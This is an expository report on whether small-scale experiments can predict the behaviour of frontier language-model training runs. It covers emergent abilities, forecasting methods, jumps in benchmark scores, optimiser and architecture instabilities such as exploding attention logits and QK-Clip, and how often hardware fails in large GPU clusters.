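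Some of these patterns differed between research groups. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell as loss decreased in one group's models but followed a smooth curve in another's. The two groups used different models and different numbers of answer choices. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, which of two training collections looked better depended on whether researchers measured loss on web text or on computer code. The data came from only two projects, and better methods might make more tasks predictable. But a team that has only a few small models cannot assume that its task is one of the predictable ones.

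### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Some jumps persist when researchers use a finer score. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start of training as loss fell. The other four were English and Chinese versions of school and professional exams and of mathematics word problems. On these, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which its scores began to climb.

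For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can change by any amount, and found the same threshold. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, did improve before the threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues had used this score to remove jumps. However, a model can improve its Brier score without knowing any more about the answer, by spreading its probability evenly over four options instead of giving most of it to wrong ones. A smooth curve may therefore reflect something other than progress towards the ability.

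The threshold depended on loss, not on the number of parameters. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens, followed the same curve as one with 32 billion. Training the smaller model took about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/3,700 of a 10^26 FLOP run. For these tasks, researchers could study the ability in a small model if they trained it for long enough.

Developers can forecast loss well, so if they knew the loss at which an ability appears, they could forecast the ability too. But Du and colleagues found their threshold of 2.2 by training models past it, and it applies only to their mixture of text, because losses on different collections of text are not comparable. Lourie and colleagues accept that, even when models with equal loss have equal abilities, it is often hard to know in advance what those abilities will be.

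### Looking past the threshold by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to estimate the threshold at which an ability appears by using models that have not reached it. They used saved checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion parameters, which scored at about chance on four tests when the prompt included a few examples. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss, so weaker models could now do the task, and more fine-tuning examples moved the threshold further in that direction.

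They described the shift with a formula. If *E* is the loss at which scores begin to rise and *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, then

*E*(*D*) = *k* · (log *D*)^α + *c*,

where *k*, α and *c* come from the fine-tuning results. Setting *D* to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt gives the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four were within 0.1 nats of the true threshold.

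The forecasts did not reach far ahead. By leaving out the stronger checkpoints, Snell and colleagues found they could predict the threshold from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K (mathematics word problems), 2.3 times less on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical), and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. They contrast this with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, whose forecasts concerned abilities that smaller models already had.

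Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult coding benchmark. Fine-tuning suggested that a model trained on the same data would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The predicted loss at that threshold was 0.15 nats below the loss of the largest LLaMA 2 model. By the same conversion from loss to parameters, an error of 0.1 nats, which they counted as a success, could change the predicted model size by a factor of nearly three.

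Fine-tuning also needs examples of the task. Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well for abilities that combine many skills, such as an agent's ability to carry out a long job on a computer.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use a finer measure instead. Like Koh and colleagues, they run a small model over an expert's worked solutions and record how well it predicts each step. A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step when given the earlier ones. From each run they calculate 80 statistics, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's top five predictions and how uncertain its predictions are.

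They used some benchmarks to learn which statistics to trust, then ranked 18 models on benchmarks they had held back. Their rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on ordinary text. They also ranked Magnusson and colleagues' 25 text collections as accurately as direct testing did, with about 10,000 times less compute. They forecast scores over an 18-fold increase in compute during training, with about half the error of other methods.

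These results support using small experiments to choose between recipes. However, the statistics had to be calibrated on models and tasks with known scores, and no single statistic worked everywhere. The best one reached a correlation of only 0.62, even when the researchers already knew the answers when choosing it. Even a good ranking doesn't show when a particular ability will become reliable enough to use.

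### Luck between training runs

Most studies of emergence train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. The share that had learned rose gradually with model size.

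Training a single model of each size might show a sudden jump if the run at one size fell in the failing group and the run at the next size fell in the successful one. With another seed, the same sizes might give a smooth line. The split between failing and successful runs remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so scoring by accuracy did not cause it.

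There was still a minimum size. Models with one layer never learned to handle the longer numbers, however wide they were, but some models with three layers did. Most models succeeded only at larger sizes, so a study with one run per size would overestimate the minimum. Suppose a model with a tenth of the full model's parameters takes a hundredth of the compute to train, and one such run in five acquires an ability. Fourteen of these runs would have a 96% chance of showing the ability at least once, and would together take 14% of the compute of one full-size run.

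Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in models with 500 million parameters after resetting their last layers and training them further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, only some of the 80 versions learned to answer in the required format. Models with 1.5 billion parameters always learned to do so. This is weaker evidence about frontier models, because resetting a few layers does not reproduce the variation between complete training runs.

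*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares complete training runs of Pythia, a set of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training. It covers ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned this earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds.

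In each run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart for most of the run, so a rise that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous. The jump coincided with a change in attention heads, the parts of the model that choose which earlier tokens to use. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, the earlier model recovered most of the ability.

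That experiment identifies a cause in models small enough for a university laboratory to study. It does not yet give a forecast, because the researchers needed the later checkpoint to know which patterns to copy. It is also unknown whether abilities such as writing working software depend on a few attention patterns in the same way.

### Recent jumps in benchmark scores

ARC-AGI-3 is one of two benchmarks that showed very large gains in 2025 and 2026. It consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April) reports that the best score by a leading model when the benchmark was released was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation treats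 the last figure, measured with its standard harness (the software that presents the tasks to a model and passes on its actions), as the like-for-like score.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Between those two scores, in June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the test, replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

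Scores like these can leap while ability rises steadily. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score of a system with capability *C* on a benchmark of difficulty *D* as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where α controls how steeply the score rises. The curve is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. Inverting it for ARC-AGI-3 gives values of α(*C* − *D*) of −5.3 in March, −0.8 in July and 0.5 in September. That is a rise of about 1 per month in both periods, although the score gained 30 points in the first and 33 in the second, which was only a third as long. Three points from different products are thin evidence for a steady trend, and scores near zero are sensitive to small differences. In March, moreover, a forecaster would have known neither α nor *D*.

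Ho and colleagues identified this problem before the jumps. They estimated that the hardest benchmarks were well beyond the best models of 2025, but warned that they had probably overestimated the difficulty, since most scores lay on the flat part of the curve. Progress looks smoother when many benchmarks are combined. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026), close to the rate of 15 points a year that Epoch AI had measured since 2024.

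These gains don't isolate the effect of training compute, because the scores come from two companies' successive products, which may also have differed in architecture, data, reinforcement learning and time spent on each answer. After a benchmark is released, developers can also train models for the kind of task it contains. Ho and colleagues found signs of such specialisation, with Anthropic's models doing better than expected on a coding benchmark and Google's on one that used images.

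Changing only the harness can affect a score as much as changing the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The model's parameters were the same, yet the 37-point difference is larger than the gain between July and September. To isolate the effect of compute, a developer would have to train one recipe at several sizes and test each model with the same harness. Testing checkpoints from a single run would take less compute and would at least show the effect of longer training.

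### Which questions need a large model

Small models will often be enough to show which of two training recipes is better for a skill the developer can already name, if a finer measure of that skill changes before the ordinary score does. To compare datasets, the developer can also start from a model that already has the skill. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes work by Blakeney and colleagues, who continued training a partly trained model on each candidate dataset to estimate how good a model trained on that dataset from the start would be.

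If every small model scores at chance and finer measures show no improvement, fine-tuning may still give some warning of an ability. At the compute ratios that Snell and colleagues found, warning for a run of 10^26 FLOP would require fine-tuning models trained with about 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, if the method works at that scale at all. Models that large would be expensive to train separately, but the method works with checkpoints, so a developer could use one saved partway through the frontier run and need extra compute only for the fine-tuning.

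Nobody can prepare fine-tuning examples for an ability that nobody has thought to test, and Wei and colleagues stress that the full range of tasks a language model can do from a prompt is probably unknown. Finding new abilities therefore requires the large model, but not an extra training run, because the developer can test a model it was going to train anyway. The developer gets no advance notice of abilities found this way, which matters most when they are dangerous.

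A low score at moderate size can also mislead researchers. When GPT-3 failed on Word in Context, OpenAI's researchers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be responsible, and proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. PaLM later succeeded with the same general design and about eight times as much compute. From the failed test alone, OpenAI could not tell whether GPT-3 had the wrong design or was too small.

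## Why do large training runs become unstable, and can small runs reproduce the fault?

Training can break down, and in a large run this can waste weeks of computation on thousands of chips. The usual sign is a loss spike, a sudden rise in the loss. *EnergyCal* (2026), a study of such spikes, detects them by comparing each loss with the median and typical scatter of the 101 losses before it. Many spikes fade by themselves, but others grow until the model predicts little better than it did before training, at which point the run has diverged. *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability* (2026) cites the developers of GLM-130B, a language model with 130 billion parameters, who ran into unexpected loss spikes and divergence at that size. Teams often discover these faults in their largest runs, but most of the known causes depend on quantities that a small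 model can also reach.

### How a run breaks down

The simplest cause of instability is a learning rate that is too high for the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss depends on a single parameter θ as *L* = ½λθ², which has curvature λ and its minimum at θ = 0. The gradient is λθ, so a training step with learning rate η replaces θ with (1 − ηλ)θ. If ηλ is 1.9, each step overshoots the minimum but lands 10% closer to it on the other side. If ηλ is 2.1, each step lands 10% further away, and after 50 steps θ is more than 100 times its starting value. Plain gradient descent is therefore unstable when η exceeds 2/λ.

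A real model's loss has a different curvature in every direction, and the direction with the highest curvature limits how large the learning rate can be. Earlier research summarised by Wortsman and colleagues found that this highest curvature tends to rise during training until the learning rate is no longer stable. The loss then jumps, the parameters move to a flatter region, and stable training resumes. This may explain many of the spikes that fade by themselves.

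Most developers of language models have used Adam or its variant AdamW, optimisers that divide each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. This changes the stability limit and makes the number of steps the optimiser averages over important. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been 0.001, and one batch (the set of texts processed in one step) contains odd text that raises it to 0.1. If Adam averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 steps, the divisor rises too little, and the parameter moves about 3.3 times as far as usual. If it averages over roughly 20 steps, the divisor rises so much that the parameter moves only half as far as usual. Several teams got rid of loss spikes by averaging over fewer steps.

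Attention can also fail. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, and it compares the query with a key from each earlier token. The result is an attention logit,

*z*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*,

where *d* is the length of the lists. A function called softmax turns the logits into weights that add up to 1, and these decide how much each earlier token counts. If one token has a logit of 1 and three others have 0, the first gets 48% of the weight. If all the logits grow tenfold, it gets 99.99%. The model then reads from a single token, and small changes to the queries and keys barely alter the weights, so training gets almost no signal with which to correct them. Since each logit is a product, doubling the parameters behind both the queries and the keys quadruples it. Researchers at Google reported this failure in an image model with 22 billion parameters.

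A similar drift can affect the model's output. The model gives each token *i* in its vocabulary an output logit *y*ᵢ, and the token's probability is e^*y*ᵢ/*Z*, where *Z* is the sum of e^*y*ⱼ over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop the logits from drifting together towards very large negative values. The 16-bit formats often used for training round large numbers coarsely. Just below 1,000, one common format can represent only multiples of 4, and a difference of 4 between two logits makes one token about 55 times as likely as the other.

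### The standard remedies

Query-key normalisation rescales every query and key to a standard length before the model multiplies them, which stops growing parameters from inflating the attention logits. To control the output logits, developers add a penalty of α(log *Z*)² to the loss, usually with α = 0.0001. The penalty is only 0.01 nats if log *Z* drifts to −10, but at −100 it is 1 nat, which is large enough to pull the logits back.

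Warm-up gives the curvature time to fall before the steps reach full size. Gradient clipping limits the damage from bad batches by shrinking any gradient longer than a set limit. Both control the size of the steps, whatever makes them dangerous, while normalisation and the output penalty each remove one particular cause. Developers can therefore apply clipping before they understand a fault, but it may only reduce the symptoms.

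### Reproducing the faults in small models

Wortsman and colleagues trained models from a few million to 4.8 billion parameters, normally on about 13 billion tokens each, and varied the peak learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.3. They summarised each model's stability as its learning-rate sensitivity,

*S* = E[min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*],

where ℓ(η) is the final loss at learning rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training, ℓ* is the best loss at any rate they tried, and E is the average over those rates. A diverged run counts as no better than an untrained model, so a model that trains well only in a narrow range of learning rates has a high sensitivity.

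At high learning rates, the attention logits grew out of control in two models whose sizes differed by a factor of 1,000. With query-key normalisation, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. The output logits of a model with only 2.4 million parameters drifted towards the end of training at a learning rate of 0.1. That run used millions of times less compute than PaLM, the Google model whose developers had reported the problem. The output penalty fixed the drift at every model size.

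Sensitivity still rose with size after these remedies, and adding layers raised it faster than widening them. Dividing the learning rate by the width, as in the hyperparameter-transfer method, kept the best learning rate steady, but models still needed normalisation at high rates.

Wortsman and colleagues then used smaller models to predict a failure in a larger one. For each model size and learning rate, they recorded the largest attention logit after 2,000 of the 100,000 training steps. Every run in which it exceeded 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the smaller models' logits and predicted that the next size up, 4.8 billion parameters, would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained that model and it diverged, with a largest logit close to the prediction.

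The researchers had found the danger level of 10,000 for attention logits by watching runs fail, so they also looked for it without changing the model's size or learning rate. They forced the logits of a 10-million-parameter model to chosen values. Its loss began to worsen when the logits reached about 1,000. By 10,000, its loss was worse than that of a model that predicts each token from only the previous one.

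One of their predictions concerned a poorly documented fault. AdamW adds a tiny constant, ε, to its divisor to avoid dividing by zero, 10^−8 by default. Gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, and at the largest scale their typical size was close to ε. When the two are equal, ε halves the step, and as gradients shrink further the parameters almost stop moving. Lowering ε to 10^−15 improved the loss of the model with 4.8 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.3.

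This is better evidence that small runs can reveal faults in advance than the reproduction of the two known faults. But the learning rate was far above normal, and the researchers did not show that ε had harmed any real training run.

The study's own experiments also covered only slow divergences, and it relied on other people's work for fast loss spikes. It trained with AdamW on one collection of web text, and its models had no mixture-of-experts layers. Many recent models have these layers, which contain alternative blocks and use only a few of them for each token. Later large runs changed several of these conditions at once.

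### Muon

Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, had its early successes in contests to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. AdamW rescales each parameter's update separately, whereas Muon adjusts the update to each matrix of parameters as a whole, so that it changes the matrix equally strongly in every direction.

In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), Jingyuan Liu and colleagues at Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, adapted Muon to larger models. *AdaMuon* (2025) describes the two problems they dealt with. First, the parameters could grow too large for 16-bit numbers, so they added weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Second, Muon updates only matrices and Adam handles the remaining parameters, so the two optimisers needed separate learning rates. They multiplied Muon's updates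 by 0.2√max(*m*, *n*), where *m* and *n* are the dimensions of the matrix, to match the typical size of Adam's.

An engineer could work out on paper that the square root is needed. The typical entry of a Muon update has size 1/√max(*m*, *n*), which is 0.036 for a matrix 768 wide and 0.012 for one 7,168 wide. Without a correction, a learning rate suited to the small model would move each parameter of the large one a third as far. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that Kimi K2 used the same factor of 0.2 and DeepSeek-V4 used 0.18.

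Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. By the usual approximation, its pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that attention logits exploded more often with Muon than with AdamW. Moonshot saw such an explosion before the large run, in a model that had 53 billion parameters and used 9 billion for each token. Its largest attention logits quickly passed 1,000, a level that in Moonshot's experience usually leads to instability, including large spikes and occasional divergence.

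Moonshot hypothesizes that the cause is Muon's updates, which are equally strong in all directions, whereas a typical Adam update is strong in only a few. Muon may therefore be more likely to reinforce directions that are already large in the parameter matrix, and multiplying queries by keys would then compound the growth.

Moonshot could not use query-key normalisation, because its memory-saving form of attention never builds the full keys when the model is in use, so it invented a rule called QK-Clip. After each training step, if the largest logit *S* in an attention head exceeds 100, the rule multiplies the parameters that produce the head's queries and the parameters that produce its keys by √(100/*S*). If the logit is 400, for example, both sets of parameters are halved, which brings the logit back to 100. The rule treats the parts of the queries and keys that encode position slightly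 differently. In K2's first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads triggered the rule at least once. After that, every head stayed below the threshold without it. The loss had no spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens.

A smaller run therefore revealed K2's fault in time. K2 used about 3.6 times as much compute per token as the trial model, and the logits rose early, so the trial did not need to last as long as the full run. An even smaller run would have needed a measurement other than the loss to reveal the fault. Moonshot also trained two models with 3 billion parameters, 0.5 billion of them used for each token, to check that clipping did no harm. The loss was nearly the same with and without clipping.

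Wortsman and colleagues raised the learning rate until a small model failed, and this approach seems to work for Muon too. *Musec* (2026) reports a sweep of learning rates from 0.01 to 0.8 on small models of the kind used in the speed contests. At the highest rate, Muon failed at all three model sizes, while Muon with QK-Clip failed at two and ended with a much worse loss at the third. Attention logits are therefore probably not the only thing that can go wrong with Muon, and researchers can look for the other causes in small experiments.

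A stress test at high learning rates still needs a theory of what it measures. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in small image models, Muon trains stably above the curvature limit that applies to optimisers like Adam. The paper leaves open where Muon's own limit lies. A developer who judged Muon by Adam's limit would expect instability at settings where Muon trains stably.

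Measurements on small models also depend on the rest of the design. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) looked for exploding logits in a model with 160 million parameters and found none, but the model used query-key normalisation, which is a remedy for the problem. The result is consistent with the remedy working, but does not show whether logits would explode in a model of that size without it.

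Even normalisation can fail, depending on how developers apply it. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model based on OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model that normalises the queries and keys of all the heads in a layer together. When the developers trained this design with Muon, a few heads grew much larger than the others, the attention logits kept rising, and the gradients eventually spiked. The shared normalisation fixes the total size across a layer, but one head can account for most of it. The fault disappeared when the developers normalised each head separately.

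In 2023, Wortsman and colleagues compared the two ways of normalising in small models and found that separate normalisation did better. Their experiment used AdamW, so it did not show the failure with Muon, but it pointed to the right choice with a tiny fraction of the compute. The later fault came from combining Muon with one form of normalisation, and testing the two together at a modest size exposed it.

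Other developers have since treated exploding logits as a known hazard. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a run that used QK-Clip with the same threshold of 100, raised the threshold to 200 for training on long texts, and checked the logits every 10 steps. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek did not need clipping because its new attention design allowed the queries and keys to be normalised directly.

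### Hyper-connections

In a standard language model, each layer adds its output to a running signal, *x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + *F*(*x*ₗ). A signal from an early layer therefore passes unchanged to later ones, which helps keep deep networks stable. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, split the signal into several parallel streams and mix them at each layer with a small learned matrix. A signal that passes through many layers is multiplied by each layer's matrix in turn.

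In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this design at DeepSeek with four streams in a model with 27 billion parameters. The loss surged around step 12,000, as the gradients became unstable. Together, the matrices amplified a signal by a factor that peaked at about 3,000, when ideally it would be 1.

Small errors compound quickly with depth. If each matrix amplified the signal by 14%, 20 of them would multiply it by about 14, and 60 would multiply it by about 2,600. A shallow model could therefore look stable even if its matrices were as bad as those of a deep one.

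Xie and colleagues fix this by requiring each matrix to have no negative entries and rows and columns that each add up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and a product of such matrices has the same property, so the error no longer compounds with depth. Their software meets the condition only approximately, but the largest amplification was about 1.6. The constrained model's final loss was 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's.

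Despite the surge, the unconstrained 27-billion-parameter model beat the ordinary one on all eight benchmarks that Xie and colleagues tested, and the constrained model beat the unconstrained one on seven. The researchers were concerned that the instability would prevent the design from working at larger scales.

A much smaller experiment might well have shown this fault, because the danger follows from the algebra of multiplying unconstrained matrices. An engineer can compute the amplification from a checkpoint with a single pass through some text. A deep, narrow model would need little compute to test, since the compute rises only in proportion to the number of layers. But Xie and colleagues report results at 3 and 9 billion parameters only for the constrained and ordinary designs, so their data do not show how small a model can be and still develop the fault. The surge also came thousands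 of steps into the run, so a shorter test that recorded only the loss would have missed it.

### The Marin 32B run

The best public record of a run going wrong comes from Marin, an open project that trains language models and publishes its working notes. Neither its model with 8 billion parameters (8B) nor a 70B trial run had needed query-key normalisation, although the 8B model had a different fault late in training. Marin then trained a 32B model using the 8B recipe, with a higher peak learning rate to suit the larger size.

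The loss had many more spikes than in the earlier runs, but it recovered after each one. According to Marin's notes, the run also looked healthy because the 32B model was far ahead of the project's smaller models at equal compute. Some outside advisers told the team the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), a shorter account of the run, reports that the spikes became persistent at around step 70,000.

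Marin had already tried several ways of limiting the size of its training steps. The gradient norm was usually about 0.2, so the team lowered its clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.2 at step 56,400. It then clipped unusually large parameter updates, because these always came before the loss spikes, and added a rule to skip suspicious steps. These measures reduced the spikes but did not end them, and the team accidentally turned off update clipping for several thousand steps. At step 80,000, after 2.7 trillion tokens, spikes appeared that the team could not prevent.

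The team restarted from the checkpoint at step 80,000 with a rebuilt record of past updates, but the spikes came back after a few thousand steps. It also switched to Muon without much tuning, and the loss eventually began to climb. Finally, it added query-key normalisation to the model and continued from the same checkpoint. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens. The spikes disappeared, and the next 80,000 steps were stable.

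Marin's run is unusually clean evidence for the remedy because it kept the model's dimensions the same and changed only the normalisation, apart from a fresh 1,000-step warm-up. The warm-up alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, since the earlier restart had helped for only a few thousand steps. The best published comparison Raschka found for *qk norm*, from the OLMo 2 developers, changed query-key normalisation and the position of the normalisation layers together, so nobody can tell how much each reduced the spikes.

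A minimum parameter count alone does not explain the failure, since the 8B and 70B runs worked without query-key normalisation and the one in between did not. However, the 70B run was a trial, and trials are often short. If it stopped early, it could not have shown a fault that took trillions of tokens to become fatal. The learning rate and the length of the run probably mattered as much as its size. Marin notes that the developers of Llama 3 seem to have trained much larger models without this normalisation, so careful tuning may be enough to keep a run stable.

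By 2023, Wortsman and colleagues had used small runs to show that, without query-key normalisation, the highest safe learning rate falls as models grow. Stability at 8 billion parameters was therefore poor evidence of stability at 32 billion under a higher rate. Marin's team knew of such reports and considered using the normalisation, but admits that success at 8B made it overconfident. The team could have checked for instability with little compute by training the 8B model at increasing learning rates and recording the largest attention logits. Nobody has published that test for this recipe, so it is uncertain whether it would have predicted an instability that appeared so late in training.

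Marin did apply another lesson from its 8B model to its 32B model. The 8B model had diverged late in training, when the learning rate was already low, because the output layer's parameters kept growing. The output penalty stopped this, and the 32B run used it from the start. Wortsman and colleagues had found output drift at high learning rates, and their sweeps would not have shown that it can also arise late in training at a low one.

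Near step 190,000, during the last phase of training, the loss on the training text shifted suddenly to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text didn't change. The model was fine, but Marin had shuffled its data with a simple arithmetic formula that could put related texts close together. A better shuffle removed the problem. A programmer could have checked the order of the texts without training any model.

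### Finding a fault before the large run

Researchers could have studied each of these faults in a model well below frontier size once they knew what to measure. Even Marin's whole run took only about 1/80 of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. Reproducing a known fault can take far less. The largest models that Wortsman and colleagues trained used roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/260,000 of such a run.

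Developers looking for an unfamiliar fault have to choose what to measure without knowing which measurements will matter. Loss is a poor choice on its own, because it looked normal in Moonshot's smallest models and looked good at Marin when the 32B model was already in trouble. Recording the largest attention logits, the amplification between layers, and the sizes of the gradients and updates takes little extra compute. Extrapolating these quantities across a few model sizes can reveal a limit that the next size will cross. This can only catch faults that affect the recorded quantities, and a new optimiser or architecture may require measuring another one, as hyper-connections did.

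Some faults will probably still appear first in the largest run. *DeepSeek-V4* describes instability in training at the scale of a trillion parameters. DeepSeek responded by rolling back the run, changing how the model assigned tokens to experts, and capping values inside the model's feed-forward layers. To show that the fault occurs only at that scale, the developers would have to train smaller models with the same recipe for as many steps, monitor the same quantities, and find that the models remained stable.

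When a fault appears in a large run, developers can investigate it by rerunning only the steps since the last checkpoint. Two continuations of one checkpoint normally drift apart, because chips add numbers in varying order and rounding makes the sums differ slightly. DeepSeek wrote software that keeps the order fixed, partly so that engineers could trace the numerical causes of loss spikes. If a spike occurs at step 80,000 and the last checkpoint is from step 79,000, an exact replay takes about 1% of the compute already spent, but it still needs enough chips to hold the full-size model.

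## Which failures come from the number of machines?

A loss spike can come from a chip's arithmetic errors as well as from the way a model learns. Faults in chips, cables and switches become more frequent as developers add machines, even if the model stays the same. So do software bugs that occur only once in an enormous number of operations. These failures are a strong reason to run experiments at full scale, although engineers can study many of them at a much smaller scale.

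### How often something breaks

Suppose a chip works for *M* hours on average before it fails, and chips fail independently of one another. A cluster of *N* chips then has a failure every

*t* = *M*/*N* hours.

If *M*, the average time between failures for one chip, is 50,000 hours (nearly six years), then 1,000 chips have a failure about every 50 hours, 16,000 about every 3 hours, and 100,000 about every half hour. The chance of running for *h* hours without a failure is e^(−*h*/*t*), where *t* is the average time between failures across all the chips. The chance of a whole day without a failure is 62% with 1,000 chips and about 1 in 2,000 with 16,000.

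One failure usually stops the whole job, because developers train most large models synchronously. Each chip computes its share of a step, then exchanges results with the others before the next step starts. If one chip drops out, the rest wait until the job restarts from its last checkpoint.

The same arithmetic applies to network parts. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip in most of these clusters), the first job failure would probably come within half an hour, even if the link between each GPU and the network lasted five years on average.

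*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the best-known count of interruptions in a real run. Over 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, Meta had 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned. The other 419 came every 3.1 hours on average, almost exactly what the formula predicts for *M* = 50,000. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Automated systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

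The table compares Llama 3 with two older runs described in *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) and two larger Meta jobs described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The last column estimates *M* by multiplying the number of GPUs by the hours between failures.

| Training job | GPUs | Hours between failures | GPU-hours per failure |
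|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 84 to 168 | 32,000 to 65,000 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | about 8 | about 8,000 |
| Llama 3 405B | about 16,000 | 3.1 | 51,000 |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.6 | 83,000 |
| Meta, larger cluster | about 100,000 | 0.3 | 30,000 |

The estimates of *M* differ by a factor of ten, partly because the BLOOM figure covers only GPU failures while the OPT figure includes other causes. The formula is therefore a good guide to how failures grow with cluster size, but a team has to measure *M* on its own machines.

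Even then, the forecast can be wrong. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in the 32,000-GPU job. With eight GPUs in each server, that rate implies a failure every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, but they report one every 18 minutes. They do not explain the gap. The two figures may measure different things, or the larger cluster, which spans several buildings, may have more parts that can fail.

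### Restarting takes longer too

Frequent failures waste more time when restarts are slow. The 32,000-GPU job was doing useful training 95% to 97% of the time. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues found that a restart took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, 10-minute restarts leave only 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%. Restarts are slow partly because all the GPUs have to reconnect to one another, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

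Their remedy was to split the cluster into 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs, each with a full copy of the model. If a GPU fails, its group drops out and the other 11 continue. In each 18-minute cycle, the whole cluster now stops for about 3 minutes, runs at 11/12 capacity for 7, and at full capacity for 8. Useful training rises to (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18, or 80%. At that rate, 72 days' worth of training takes 90 days, compared with 164 days at 44%.

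They tested the design on 98,000 GPUs by deliberately shutting down one group. The stall that followed lasted longer than they expected. They traced about 45 seconds of the excess to a bug that added needless work, and another 45 seconds to a system that smooths out sudden changes in the cluster's power use. Stopping all 98,000 GPUs at once had triggered that system. A stall in a job of a few hundred GPUs would probably have changed the power use too little to trigger it.

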